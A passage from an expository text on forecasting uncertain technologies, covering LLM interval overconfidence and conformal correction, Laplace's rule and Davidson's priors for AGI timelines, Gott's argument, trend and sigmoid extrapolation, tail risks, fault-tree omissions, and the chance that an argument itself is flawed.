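Moore called overprecision a property of thinking systems, and language models also give intervals that are too narrow. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) built a test called FermiEval from 1,000 estimation problems, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Each correct answer is a power of ten, in this case 10¹³. When they tested small, inexpensive models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the models' 99% intervals contained the answer only about 65% of the time.

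As with people, the requested percentage made little difference to the hit rate. Intervals from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini contained the true value 63% of the time when the researchers asked for 90%, 59% for 95% and 64% for 99%. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model draws on only part of its own probability distribution each time it answers, as if looking through a tunnel. If that part always holds 65% of the probability, an interval that covers 99% of it will have a hit rate of about 64%.

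This theory suggests an unusual remedy, asking the model the same question many times. Suppose the tunnel covers 60% of the distribution and starts at a random point each time. When asked for a 90% interval, the model gives the 5th percentile of its tunnel as the lower end, which could be anywhere from the 3rd to the 43rd percentile of the full distribution. The 5th percentile of all those lower ends is exactly the 5th percentile of the full distribution, and the 95th percentile of the upper ends is likewise its 95th percentile. But this depends on the tunnel theory being true, which the hit rates alone don't establish.

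Epstein and colleagues also tried something close to the bin method, building intervals from the probability that GPT-4o-mini assigned to each possible power of ten. The hit rate for 90% intervals rose from 63% to 85%, but the average interval score worsened from 27.9 to 33.3, so the extra hits didn't make up for the extra width. At the 95% and 99% levels, the score improved.

A method called conformal prediction worked best. The researchers give the model practice questions and record how far each answer fell outside its interval, using a negative number if it fell inside. They sort these distances from smallest to largest. With 500 practice questions and a target of 90%, they take the 451st distance and extend every new interval by that amount at both ends. Widening the practice intervals this way would have captured about 90% of the practice answers, so it should capture about 90% of new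 answers too. The corrected intervals had nearly the right hit rates. Averaged over the three models, the interval score fell by about 25% at the 90% level and 59% at the 99% level.

AI companies have since released much more capable models, so these hit rates may not describe current ones. Whatever the model, the correction guarantees the hit rate only if the new questions are statistically indistinguishable from the practice questions. Nobody can collect 500 resolved questions about technologies like the first fusion plant, and the guarantee doesn't extend to fusion if the margin is based on questions about pennies and swimming pools. The correction also adds the same margin to every interval, which can be too small for hard questions and too large for easy ones.

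### Does practice carry over to forecasts decades ahead?

Calibration training is an informal version, for people, of the conformal correction used on models. Someone answers many questions, learns how often her intervals missed, and widens the next ones. The most impressive result that McKenzie and colleagues review came from professional auditors estimating the balances in financial accounts. Their 98% intervals contained the true value 93% of the time, and their 50% and 80% intervals were, if anything, too wide. The researchers had trained them in detail on probability distributions and let them revise their answers. But the study had no untrained comparison group, and the auditors were doing a familiar task, so we can't tell how much the training helped.

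The benefit may not carry over even from one kind of question to another. Haran and colleagues found that people who had just used bins gave ordinary 90% intervals averaging 20.8 years, against 15.6 for people who hadn't. Hu and Simmons couldn't reproduce this in what they considered a cleaner test. Winman, Hansson and Juslin had a computer adjust an interval's width until the person's stated probability matched the target. This reduced overprecision, but the same people gave narrow intervals again when they returned to the usual format. If the benefit can disappear within a single session, it would be optimistic to assume that an afternoon of practice on trivia questions improves forecasts for 2060.

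Practice could still correct part of the error. Someone who gives 60% intervals when asked for 90% can learn from quick questions that she does this, and the habit probably affects her technology forecasts too. But she can't learn from practice how much to widen a particular forecast. If she learns to double her intervals for the lengths of rivers, she knows only how large her errors about rivers are. Her errors about a new technology could be many times larger, and they may all go in the same direction if they come from one mistaken assumption about the economy or the pace of research.

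She could get more relevant practice from history. Someone else would choose inventions she doesn't know about, describe what engineers knew in a given year, and ask her for an interval for the date of first commercial use. She would learn how far her forecasts miss over decades without waiting decades for the results. The list would have to include inventions that never reached the market, or she would come to expect every technology to arrive eventually.

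## Estimating when something that has never happened will happen

A forecaster can learn from practice that her intervals are too narrow, but not where to put the interval for an invention nobody has made. She has to base that on something else, such as how long people have already tried, the trend in a related quantity, other people's forecasts, or the number of ways the invention could come about. Each of these gives a definite number, but it depends heavily on choices she makes before calculating it.

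### Ignorance in both directions

In *Overconfident Pessimism* (2012), Muehlhauser describes conversations with leading scientists, mostly computer scientists. They would agree that the future is very hard to predict, then immediately say that some difficult technology was more than fifty years away. Muehlhauser thinks these claims conflict, because if they know so little about when the technology will arrive, they have no grounds for ruling out the next fifty years.

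Saying that a technology is more than fifty years away is a stronger claim than it sounds. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a technology won't arrive within fifty years, and thinks its chance of arriving is the same every year until it does. A 10% chance over fifty years is about 0.2% a year, and at that rate the chance that the technology has arrived would take about 330 years to reach 50%. Anyone who believes that should be able to explain what makes the technology so hard to develop.

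Like Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser suspects that a forecast such as Wilbur Wright's "fifty years" only means that the forecaster can't yet see a solution. He also suspects a double standard, because announcing that AI won't arrive soon is a confident prediction, yet it feels like scientific caution, just as doubting that it will does. One reader thought the scientists were just playing the sober sceptic, who loses no prestige when a negative prediction fails. Muehlhauser advises widening the interval at both ends.

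Another reader asked how Muehlhauser could call people overconfident without counting the pessimistic predictions that came true. Muehlhauser conceded the point and withdrew the accusation, but he still thought it incoherent to claim to know little about the future while setting a firm earliest date for a technology's arrival.

A forecaster can know much more about one end of an interval than the other. If nobody has started building a 100-megawatt fusion plant and construction takes several years, she can rule out a working plant next year while having no idea whether there will be one by 2060. One of Muehlhauser's readers gave examples with stronger grounds for pessimism. Physics rules out perpetual motion. Travel at close to the speed of light is possible in principle, but engineers know roughly what it would require and that every practical form of propulsion falls far short. Another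 reader suggested checking whether easier problems of the same kind have been solved. Mathematicians can't prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, or even a weaker conjecture that should be proved first. A forecaster has good reason to be pessimistic if she can name the obstacle and say how far existing methods fall short of overcoming it, but much less reason if she simply doesn't see how to do something.

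The right width for the interval also depends on the kind of work that remains. Muehlhauser quotes Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's 2012 distinction between insight and "grind". Publishers can estimate when a video game will be finished, usually a little too optimistically, because the work is made up of many tasks whose delays partly average out. Nobody can estimate when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis in the same way, because the proof needs an idea that nobody has had. The Moon landing was mostly grind, and one reader pointed out that in 1964 it looked a few years away and certainly not a hundred.

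Another reader suggested that fusion power might need only grind. If so, a forecaster could estimate how long the known approach would take without new ideas and treat the result as a fairly late date, since a new idea could only bring it forward. But it is often hard to tell beforehand whether the remaining work needs new ideas. Engineers have built small aircraft that can also drive on roads, as yet another reader noted, but turning them into a transport system raises separate problems of safety, automation and policy.

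### Counting the years of failure

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if she knows only that it has risen every day so far. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applies Laplace's answer to inventions, counting the years people have tried and failed to invent something instead of the days the sun has risen.

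Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance *p* of success, and suppose that before the first trial every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For a given *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Averaged over all values of *p*, this comes to 1/(*n* + 1). In the same way, the average chance of *n* + *m* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that the next *m* years fail too, given that *n* already have. Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of success:

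chance of success within *m* more years = *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1)

Physicists have been trying to get useful power from fusion for about seventy years. With *n* = 70 and *m* = 10, the rule gives a 12.3% chance of success within ten years. It gives even odds within 71 years, and its 80% interval runs from about 8 years to about 640. The rule produces very wide intervals, but it assigns zero probability to success never happening, because the chance of success approaches 100% as *m* grows.

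Another forecaster might argue that nobody could seriously try to build a fusion power plant until certain magnets and computers existed, and so count only the last twenty years. With *n* = 20, the chance of success in the next ten years rises to 32.3%, even though the two forecasters disagree only about when serious attempts began.

The answer can also depend on what counts as a trial. At the start of a project, the rule gives a 91% chance of success within ten years if each trial lasts one year, 83% if it lasts two years, and 99% if it lasts a month. After seventy years of failure, the length of a trial hardly matters, and the chance for the next ten years stays between 12.2% and 12.5%. Counting the amount of research instead of the number of years can still change the answer a great deal. If the total amount of research ever done doubles every decade, the next ten years will contain as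 much research as the whole past, and the rule gives a chance of about 50%.

The way she divides the outcomes matters too, as it did with maximum entropy. Suppose three fusion plant designs each have seventy years of failure behind them. If she applies the rule to each design separately and treats them as independent, each has a 12.3% chance of success, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 32.7%, compared with the 12.3% she got for fusion as a whole. She can't use Laplace's rule to decide which division is right.

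### Starting from something better than even odds

Davidson's main complaint about Laplace's rule is that it gives every project a 50% chance of success in its first year. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast, and a forecaster who starts out so optimistic will still be too optimistic after decades of failure.

Davidson replaces the 50% in Laplace's rule with a first-trial probability that the forecaster has to choose and defend. If it is 1/*N*, then after *n* years without success, the simplest version of his method gives a chance of *m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1) of success within *m* more years. Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. The forecaster also chooses when to start counting, what counts as a trial, and how quickly failures should lower her estimate. To illustrate the last choice, Davidson considers someone who starts with a first-trial probability of 1/100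 and then sees fifty failures. Depending on the setting, her estimate for the next year could fall to 1/600, 1/150 or 1/105. He thinks the first drop is too large and the last too small, and mostly uses the setting that gives 1/150.

Davidson applied the method to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He calculated the chance of AGI arriving by 2036, counting calendar years and using only the fact that nobody had built it by the end of 2020. The table shows some of his results, with figures for Laplace's rule added.

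| First-trial probability | Clock starts in 2000 | Clock starts in 1956 | Clock starts in 1650 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 43% | 20% | 4.1% |
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 3.3% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

AI became a research field in 1956, and by about 2000 computing power comparable to a human brain had become affordable. Counting failures from 2000 instead of 1956 more than doubles the estimated chance of success under Laplace's rule. It barely changes the estimate when the first-trial probability is 1/300, because someone who expected the work to take centuries learns little from a few decades of failure.

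The length of a trial also stops mattering if the forecaster first estimates the chance of success over a longer period. Suppose she thinks a new field has a 10% chance of success in its first twenty years. That corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/181 if trials last a year and 1/2,161 if they last a month. After 64 years of failure, both give a 6.2% chance of success in the next 16 years.

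To choose the first-trial probability, Davidson compared AGI with several groups of cases. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, which took a median of 75 years. Because a list of only successes overstates the chance of success, he adjusted for that and arrived at about 1/300. Technologies that transform work and society have been so rare that he put the chance of AGI in its first year below 1/130. A collection of notable mathematical conjectures suggested 1/170, though he doubted that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI. He also checked what the same approach would imply for other technologies. If scientists are working on ten transformative technologies and he expects fewer than one to arrive in two decades, he can't give each of them a high chance.

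He called all of these arguments fairly weak and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle. Counting years gives about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting researchers' working time gives 8%, and counting the computing power used in AI gives 15%. These figures are higher because he expected both to grow quickly. He combined the three, with some weight on AGI being impossible, and got 8%. Other reasonable choices give results from 1% to 18%.

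A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to the method, objected that there is no clear-cut "first trial" that could have a sensible probability, and called the result useless. It is hard to have an opinion about whether AI's chance of success in its first year was 1/300 or 1/1000, but 1/300 also means a 25% chance within a century. Davidson's method still requires judgement, but people can debate the 25% figure by comparing AI with other fields.

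A more serious limitation is that the method deliberately ignores how close researchers are to the goal. Davidson intended the result as a starting point for forecasters to adjust using other evidence. In 2021, he thought the probabilities it gave for the next few years were too high because the best AI systems were so far from AGI. AI systems have improved enormously since then, and forecasters now have evidence that is far more informative than the number of years without success. The method is most useful when forecasters have almost no evidence about progress.

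### Gott's argument from elapsed time

In 1993, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed an argument that doesn't use trials. If a person observes a period at a random moment between its beginning and its end, the fraction of the period that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If *n* years have passed, the period will end within *m* more years only if that fraction is at least *n*/(*n* + *m*), and the chance of this is *m*/(*n* + *m*).

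For a seventy-year wait, that gives a 12.5% chance of ending in the next ten years, almost the same as Laplace's 12.3%. The 80% interval for the remaining wait runs from one-ninth of the elapsed time to nine times the elapsed time, or about 8 to 630 years. The two arguments start from different assumptions, but both use only the length of the wait so far, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

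Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* applies similar reasoning to the trend in AI capabilities, which had lasted about seven years. Someone who knows nothing else would expect it to last about seven more years "on average" and give it a 22% chance, or 2/(7 + 2), of ending within two. Under Gott's formula, seven years is actually the median, and the average is infinite because very long continuations are probable enough.

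Gott's argument fails when the observer knows that the moment isn't random or that such periods have a typical length. A 90-year-old doesn't have an even chance of living to 180. A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* raises a subtler problem. Many more people wonder when AI will arrive near the end of the wait than early in it. If their number grows exponentially, about half of them live within one doubling time of the end. With a doubling time of ten years, the chance that the wait ends within ten years is about 50%. This assumes that the forecaster is a random member of this group. She could equally well count everyone alive, or count years instead of people, and get a different answer. She also has to choose a reference class here, although Gott's formula makes the choice easy to miss.

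### Intervals drawn from a trend

A forecaster with a series of measurements can do better than count years. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied how the costs of 53 technologies fell, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and many industrial chemicals. They picked a past date, used the previous few years of data to forecast later costs, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They repeated this for every possible date, and the resulting 6,000-plus forecasts, up to twenty years ahead, showed how large the errors usually were.

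In their basic model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock. Each shock shifts the starting point for every later year, so costs don't automatically return to the old trend line. The forecaster also has to estimate the steady amount from limited data, and the effect of any error in that estimate grows with every year she projects ahead. If she uses *m* yearly changes to forecast *τ* years ahead, her average squared error is roughly proportional to *τ* + *τ*²/*m*. The first term comes from the shocks and the second from the error in the estimated trend.

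With five yearly changes, the expression is 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 30 for ten years ahead. The typical error is the square root of the expression, so it is five times larger at ten years than at one. With 33 yearly changes, it is about 3.6 times larger. More data narrows the interval, but even unlimited data would not remove the error from accumulated shocks.

The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this basic model predicted. Shocks tended to carry over from one year to the next, and the predictions matched the errors well once Farmer and Lafond allowed for that. They could find this only by testing forecasts against later data. They cite studies showing that intervals are too narrow when forecasters take the common shortcut of fitting a line to past data and using the scatter of points around it as the margin of error.

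They then forecast the price of solar modules, which was $0.82 per watt in 2013 and had been falling by about 10% a year. From their rounded figures, the median for 2030 is about 15 cents, and the 95% interval runs from about 2 cents to $1.13. The ends are about 7.6 times the median and the median divided by 7.6, so the interval is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities that grow or shrink by percentages. In cents, it extends 13 below the median and 98 above. An interval that extended 98 cents in both directions would include negative prices. Under this forecast, there was about a 5% chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

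Farmer and Lafond probably make progress look somewhat more predictable than it is. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs hadn't clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. Someone forecasting in 1970 wouldn't have known which technologies to drop. Their method also works only for technologies that people already make and sell. Fusion electricity has no price series, so a forecaster would have to project some other quantity and decide what value of it would mean that a plant was possible. Uncertainty about that value should widen her interval too.

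### Why nobody sees the bend coming

Exponential growth has to slow eventually, so many forecasters fit an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, which rises ever faster until an inflection point and then levels off towards a ceiling. These curves often fit completed histories very well, but *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why they are so unreliable for forecasting.

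In the logistic curve, the most common S-curve, a quantity *y* grows at the rate *k*(1 − *y*/*L*)*y*, where *L* is the ceiling. While *y* is much smaller than *L*, the part in brackets is close to 1 and growth looks exponential. If *y* is now 1, growth is 1% slower than an exponential with a ceiling of 100, and 0.1% slower with a ceiling of 1,000. Slight measurement errors would hide this difference, though the ceilings differ by a factor of ten. In some other S-curves, nothing slows growth until the quantity reaches half its ceiling, so even perfect data from before that point contain no information about the ceiling.

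Someone who fits a sigmoid anyway tends to make the same error, placing the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and repeatedly fitted a curve to it as cases accumulated. The estimated inflection point kept moving forward with the date of the forecast until the real one arrived. Since the 1950s, the predicted peak in world oil production has moved later in much the same way. One paper from July 2020 predicted a total of about 14 million Covid infections worldwide, but a little over a year later the count was already at least ten times as high.

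AI provides a more recent example. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a system's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that the system completes half the time. METR reported in 2025 that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's figures for 15 leading systems and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025. The newest system in the data came out in November 2025, so the inflection point falls shortly before the end of the data, where Sandberg and colleagues would expect a premature fit to place it.

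A logistic curve is halfway to its ceiling at the inflection point, so the one Ge and colleagues fitted left room for only one more doubling after that point. METR's series continued until May 2026, and the plateau hasn't appeared. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the series in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and still describe the growth as exponential. Ge and colleagues had said that they weren't making a rigorous forecast and only wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts were. They also admitted that their measure of fit wasn't a fair comparison. The logistic curve had a much smaller average squared error, but they had fitted it to the horizons themselves, while METR had fitted the logarithms of the horizons.

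Their general point holds even though their curve failed, because steady growth until now doesn't guarantee steady growth later. The unit of measurement can also mislead. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Anyone projecting time horizons should allow for the possibility that equal steps on the chart represent unequal gains in capability.

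Sandberg and colleagues recommend using knowledge from outside the series. For example, the size of the population limits how many people an epidemic can infect. Without such a limit, they suggest treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound in most cases. A forecaster can also calculate dates for several plausible ceilings, including the possibility of no ceiling within the period she cares about, and combine the results.

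### Mixing rival forecasts

Forecasters often have to choose between two reasonable methods that give very different answers. Suppose one forecast for a technology is a bell curve centred on 2030 with a standard deviation of 3 years, and another is centred on 2045 with a standard deviation of 8 years. A forecaster who can't tell which to trust can weight them equally.

The variance of the mixture (the square of its standard deviation) is the average of the two variances plus the variance of the two central dates. The average variance is (9 + 64)/2, or 36.5. Each central date is 7.5 years from the mean of the two, which adds 7.5², or 56.25. The total is 92.75, so the standard deviation is 9.6 years, larger than that of either forecast. More than half of the variance comes from the difference between the central dates.

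People often average the ends of the intervals instead, which leaves out the disagreement between the forecasts. The two 90% intervals are about 2025 to 2035 and 2032 to 2058, so averaging their ends gives roughly 2028 to 2047. Under the mixture, that range has only about a 63% chance of containing the arrival date. The mixture's 90% interval is about 2026 to 2055. The mixture's mean is 2037, but neither method favours that year. Most of the probability lies near one forecast's central date or the other's, so the technology is more than three times as likely to arrive in 2030 as in 2037.

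The weights should change as time passes. If the technology hasn't arrived by 2033, an outcome with a 16% chance under the early forecast and a 93% chance under the late one, the weight on the early forecast should fall from 50% to about 15%. Davidson updated his combination of methods in the same way, reducing the weight on those that had assigned a higher probability to AGI by 2020.

A mixture is the right way to combine forecasts when a forecaster thinks one of them is right but doesn't know which. If two forecasters have seen different evidence about the same question, a mixture may be too wide, because their combined evidence may justify a narrower interval than either of them gave. Mixing also works only if at least one of the forecasts is roughly right, and all of them could be wrong.

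### Several routes to one invention

Sceptics often reject a technology because one step looks impossible. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Technology Forecasting* that this usually shows only that one version of the technology will fail. An invention fails only if every route to it fails. A critic could have proved that the Wright brothers' machine would never fly like a bird, but it didn't have to fly that way. The Manhattan Project pursued several ways of producing material for a bomb at the same time because each seemed likely to fail.

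Suppose there are five routes to an invention, each with a 15% chance of success by some date. If they are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.85⁵, or 44%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 56%.

The same reasoning applies to steps within one route. If an invention needs three steps and each has a 50% chance, the chance of completing all three is 12.5%. If each step can be done in two independent ways, each with a 50% chance, the chance per step rises to 75% and the chance of completing all three rises to 42%.

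These calculations depend heavily on the routes being independent, and real routes often share an obstacle. Suppose all five routes need the same new material, which has a 50% chance of being available in time. If each route has a 30% chance with the material and none without it, each still has a 15% chance overall. But the chance that at least one succeeds is 42%, down from 56% if the routes were independent. If the material has only a 20% chance and each route would then have a 75% chance, the chance of at least one success falls to 20%. If the routes all succeed or fail together, it is 15%, the same as for a single route.

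Gwern accepts that some technologies have a bottleneck like this. His example is selecting human embryos over many generations in the laboratory, which depends on turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again. He thinks there is probably only one effective way to do that. By contrast, laboratories can assemble an entire genome from scratch by several competing methods, so he expects genome synthesis to arrive first, even though embryo selection has a head start. He also accepts that physics can rule out every method at once.

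His historical examples are all successes, though, and the Manhattan and Apollo projects had almost unlimited money. Most research programmes have to divide a limited budget, so adding routes can lower each one's chance of success. He also counts redefining the problem as a way around it. That works for an inventor, but a forecaster has to answer a precisely worded question, and a 20-megawatt fusion plant wouldn't count if the question specified 100 megawatts.

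Physicists have worked on several fusion designs for decades without a commercial plant, so having many routes doesn't guarantee success. Before multiplying together each route's chance of failure, a forecaster should ask what could stop every route at once. For fusion, the shared obstacle might be competition from other energy sources rather than plasma physics. If solar power and batteries become cheap enough, investors could abandon every design in the same few years.

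## Allowing for outcomes and errors nobody has listed

A forecaster can cover every outcome for a fusion plant by dividing the possible dates into bins and adding one for "never", but the probabilities she assigns depend on the reasons she can think of for an early or a late date, and she can't think of them all. She may also have made a mistake in her method. People already discuss some obstacles, such as the possibility that cheap solar power will stop every fusion design at once, but nobody has thought of some of the others. She can roughly estimate how much probability to leave for the unknown obstacles, although one influential view is that she shouldn't try.

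### Risk, uncertainty and Black Swans

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can calculate the odds or read them from records, from uncertainty, where they have no sound way to group cases and count them. A fire insurer faces risk, while the founder of the first company of its kind faces uncertainty. Knight thought profit was the reward for bearing uncertainty. Economists now call this kind of uncertainty Knightian.

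A forecaster can face Knightian uncertainty even with a complete list of outcomes. If a bag holds red and white balls in unknown proportions, she knows the next ball will be red or white and lacks only the odds. Many Bayesians deny that she lacks even those, because the bets she would accept or refuse imply a probability. Unknown unknowns are possibilities she hasn't thought of at all, so nobody can offer her a bet on one without telling her what it is.

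Nassim Taleb made such surprises famous as "Black Swans". *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to his book *The Black Swan* (2007), defines a Black Swan as an event that lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility, and that has an extreme impact. Afterwards, people make up explanations that make it look predictable. The name comes from the Europeans who thought all swans were white until they reached Australia. Taleb also counts the failure of a highly expected event, so a technology that everyone expected but that never came could qualify. Whether an event is a Black Swan depends on the observer, so the attacks of 11 September 2001 were one for the victims but not for the attackers.

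People now use the term for three quite different things:

- **A rare event of a known kind.** An earthquake might destroy the first fusion plant, and seismologists can estimate how often earthquakes that large strike the site.
- **An extreme draw from a fat-tailed distribution**, meaning one in which extreme values are much more probable than under a bell curve. Everyone knows that large projects run late, but one that runs sixteen years late may still astonish its managers.
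- **An outcome missing from the list.** Somebody in 1930 who listed the possible power stations of 1960 would have left out uranium fission.

Better records help with forecasting earthquakes, and a better choice of distribution helps with forecasting delays, but neither would have led forecasters to list fission as a possible outcome. Taleb's first condition best fits an outcome missing from the list, but his own examples include the stock market crash of 1987, which was a familiar kind of event that was unusually large.

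### How much the tails matter

Suppose a forecaster's records show that half of all large engineering projects finish at least two years late and one in ten at least four years late (invented figures). She could fit a bell curve to them, with an average delay of 2 years and a standard deviation of 1.56 years. Or she could fit a power law to the longer delays, in which the chance falls by the same factor every time the delay doubles. It falls from 50% to 10% between two years and four, so the factor is five. For a delay *d* of two years or more:

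P(delay of at least *d*) = 0.5 × (*d*/2)^−2.32

| Delay of at least | Bell curve | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 50% | 50% |
| 4 years | 10% | 10% |
| 6 years | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| 8 years | 0.006% | 2% |
| 16 years | 1 in 7 billion billion | 0.4% |

The upper end of her 80% interval is four years under either curve. Her 99th percentile is 5.6 years under the bell curve and 10.8 under the power law, so the choice of curve matters most to someone who needs to know how long a delay could get.

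Her records may not help her choose between the bell curve and the power law. If she has data on 20 projects and the power law is correct, there is still a two-thirds chance that none of them was eight years late. She has to ask what causes delays. A bell curve is reasonable when many small, independent delays add up, but a poor choice when one delay causes others, as when a redesign drives away an investor and the search for a new one holds up the building permit.

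If the tail were even fatter, so that the chance of exceeding a given delay only halved each time that delay doubled, the average delay would be infinite. Gott's formula for the remaining wait has this kind of tail, which is why its average was infinite.

Yudkowsky uses the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management to show how much money can be lost when a model underestimates the probability of extreme events. The fund's founders included two winners of the Nobel prize in economics. In 1998 markets behaved in a way that the fund's historical model had given a negligible probability, and the fund lost more than $500 million in one day. The founders later spoke of a "ten-sigma event", meaning one ten standard deviations from the average. If daily returns followed a bell curve, the chance of a day that bad would be about 1 in 10²³.

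It is much more likely that the model was wrong. Suppose an observer had given the bell curve a 99.9% chance of being right beforehand, and thought such a day would come one day in 10,000 under any better model. After seeing it, she should favour the better model by about 10¹⁶ to 1.

### Why "all other problems" gets too little

Engineers often assess a complicated new system by drawing a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways it could fail into branches. One branch may cover all the causes not listed elsewhere, and people tend to assign it too little probability. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested this in *Fault Trees* with a tree for a car that fails to start.

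*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch of a tree of possible causes. One group saw six named branches (the battery, starting system, ignition system, fuel system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches missing. The instructions warned everyone that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

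People who saw the full tree put 7.8% under "all other problems" and another 39% under starting, ignition and mischief, the branches missing from one of the shortened trees. People who saw that shortened tree should therefore have put 46.8% under "all other problems", but they put only around 16% there. They had moved about a fifth of the missing 39% to that category and given the rest to the three causes still listed.

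A second study replicated the result and found that people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall chance that a car would fail to start. A forecaster with a short list of obstacles to a technology may make the same mistake and conclude that the technology will come soon. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students were. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that expertise helped slightly more. People who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but they still didn't allow fully for the missing causes.

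Psychologists disagree about why this happens. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may not think of the missing causes (availability). They may be unsure where a fault belongs and, for example, file a loose cable under "battery" when the full tree would have put it elsewhere (ambiguity). Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the important causes (credibility). To distinguish the explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied the credibility of their cover story and separately observed which causes people came up with.

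The explanation matters to a forecaster. Trusting the person who drew the tree is often sensible, since a mechanic's checklist usually includes the common faults. But a forecaster who wrote the list herself can't treat a missing cause as someone else's judgement that it is rare. And if missing causes don't come to mind, searching for specific ones will help her more than being told to put more in "other".

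In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed more generally that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has some support, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. People judge the probability of one description against another as its share of the two descriptions' combined support. Listing the specific possibilities that a vague description covers generally increases its support.

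For instance, a forecaster might find equal support (say 4 units each) for "plasma physics will delay the plant" and "something else will delay the plant", and put the probability of a plasma problem at 50%. If she then splits "something else" into materials (3 units), money (3) and everything else (2), its support rises to 8 and the probability of a plasma problem drops to 4/12, or 33%, even though she has learned nothing new about plasma.

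The theory implies that the probabilities people give to an event happening and not happening add up to 100%, but in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below that.

A longer list isn't always better. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich argued in 2003 that people who know little start by giving roughly equal probabilities to however many outcomes the wording of the question suggests. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication whose plan reviewers approved in advance, supports this but shows that the effect depends more on context than expected. A forecaster who lists thirty far-fetched obstacles may give them too much probability just because there are so many. As with bins, she can try a second list and see whether her probabilities change.

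### When the argument itself may be wrong

Even a complete list is no protection against a mistake in the reasoning. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from a report which concludes that the chance of some catastrophe is one in a billion. The figure is only the chance of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Writing *X* for the catastrophe, the chance that a reader should actually believe is:

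P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion to the reader's probability of catastrophe, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. If the catastrophe did happen, there would be a 99.9% chance that the argument had been flawed.

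The same calculation applies to an argument that concludes that something is impossible. P(X | sound) is then zero, but the second product remains. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva. Someone who thought his argument had only a one-in-a-million chance of being flawed, and that a flaw would leave only a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, would still get a total of 10⁻¹⁵, which is 10²⁵ times his figure.

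Allowing for the chance that a model is flawed hardly changes an ordinary forecast interval. A forecaster's model might put 80% of the probability inside an interval. If there is a 5% chance that the model is flawed, and 60% should lie outside the interval if it is, the total outside rises from 20% to 22%. But if the same model gives only a 0.1% chance of a fusion plant before 2035, and she would say 20% without the model, the total is 1.1%, eleven times as high. Each total is a weighted average of the model's forecast and a vaguer one. The comparison shows why she should distrust her model most when it gives an event almost no chance.

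Ord and colleagues accept the objection that doubt about an argument could lower the estimated probability of an event as well as raise it. But they reply that when the argument gives a probability of one in a billion, almost any other figure is higher, so doubt should raise the estimate. By the same reasoning, doubt should lower an estimate of 99.9999%.

Someone could also use the formula to forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two dangers cancel out. They accept that their own argument might be flawed. Even if there were a 90% chance that readers should take the report's one in a billion at face value, and a 10% chance that they should believe one in a million, the average would be about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

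### Where the one in a thousand comes from
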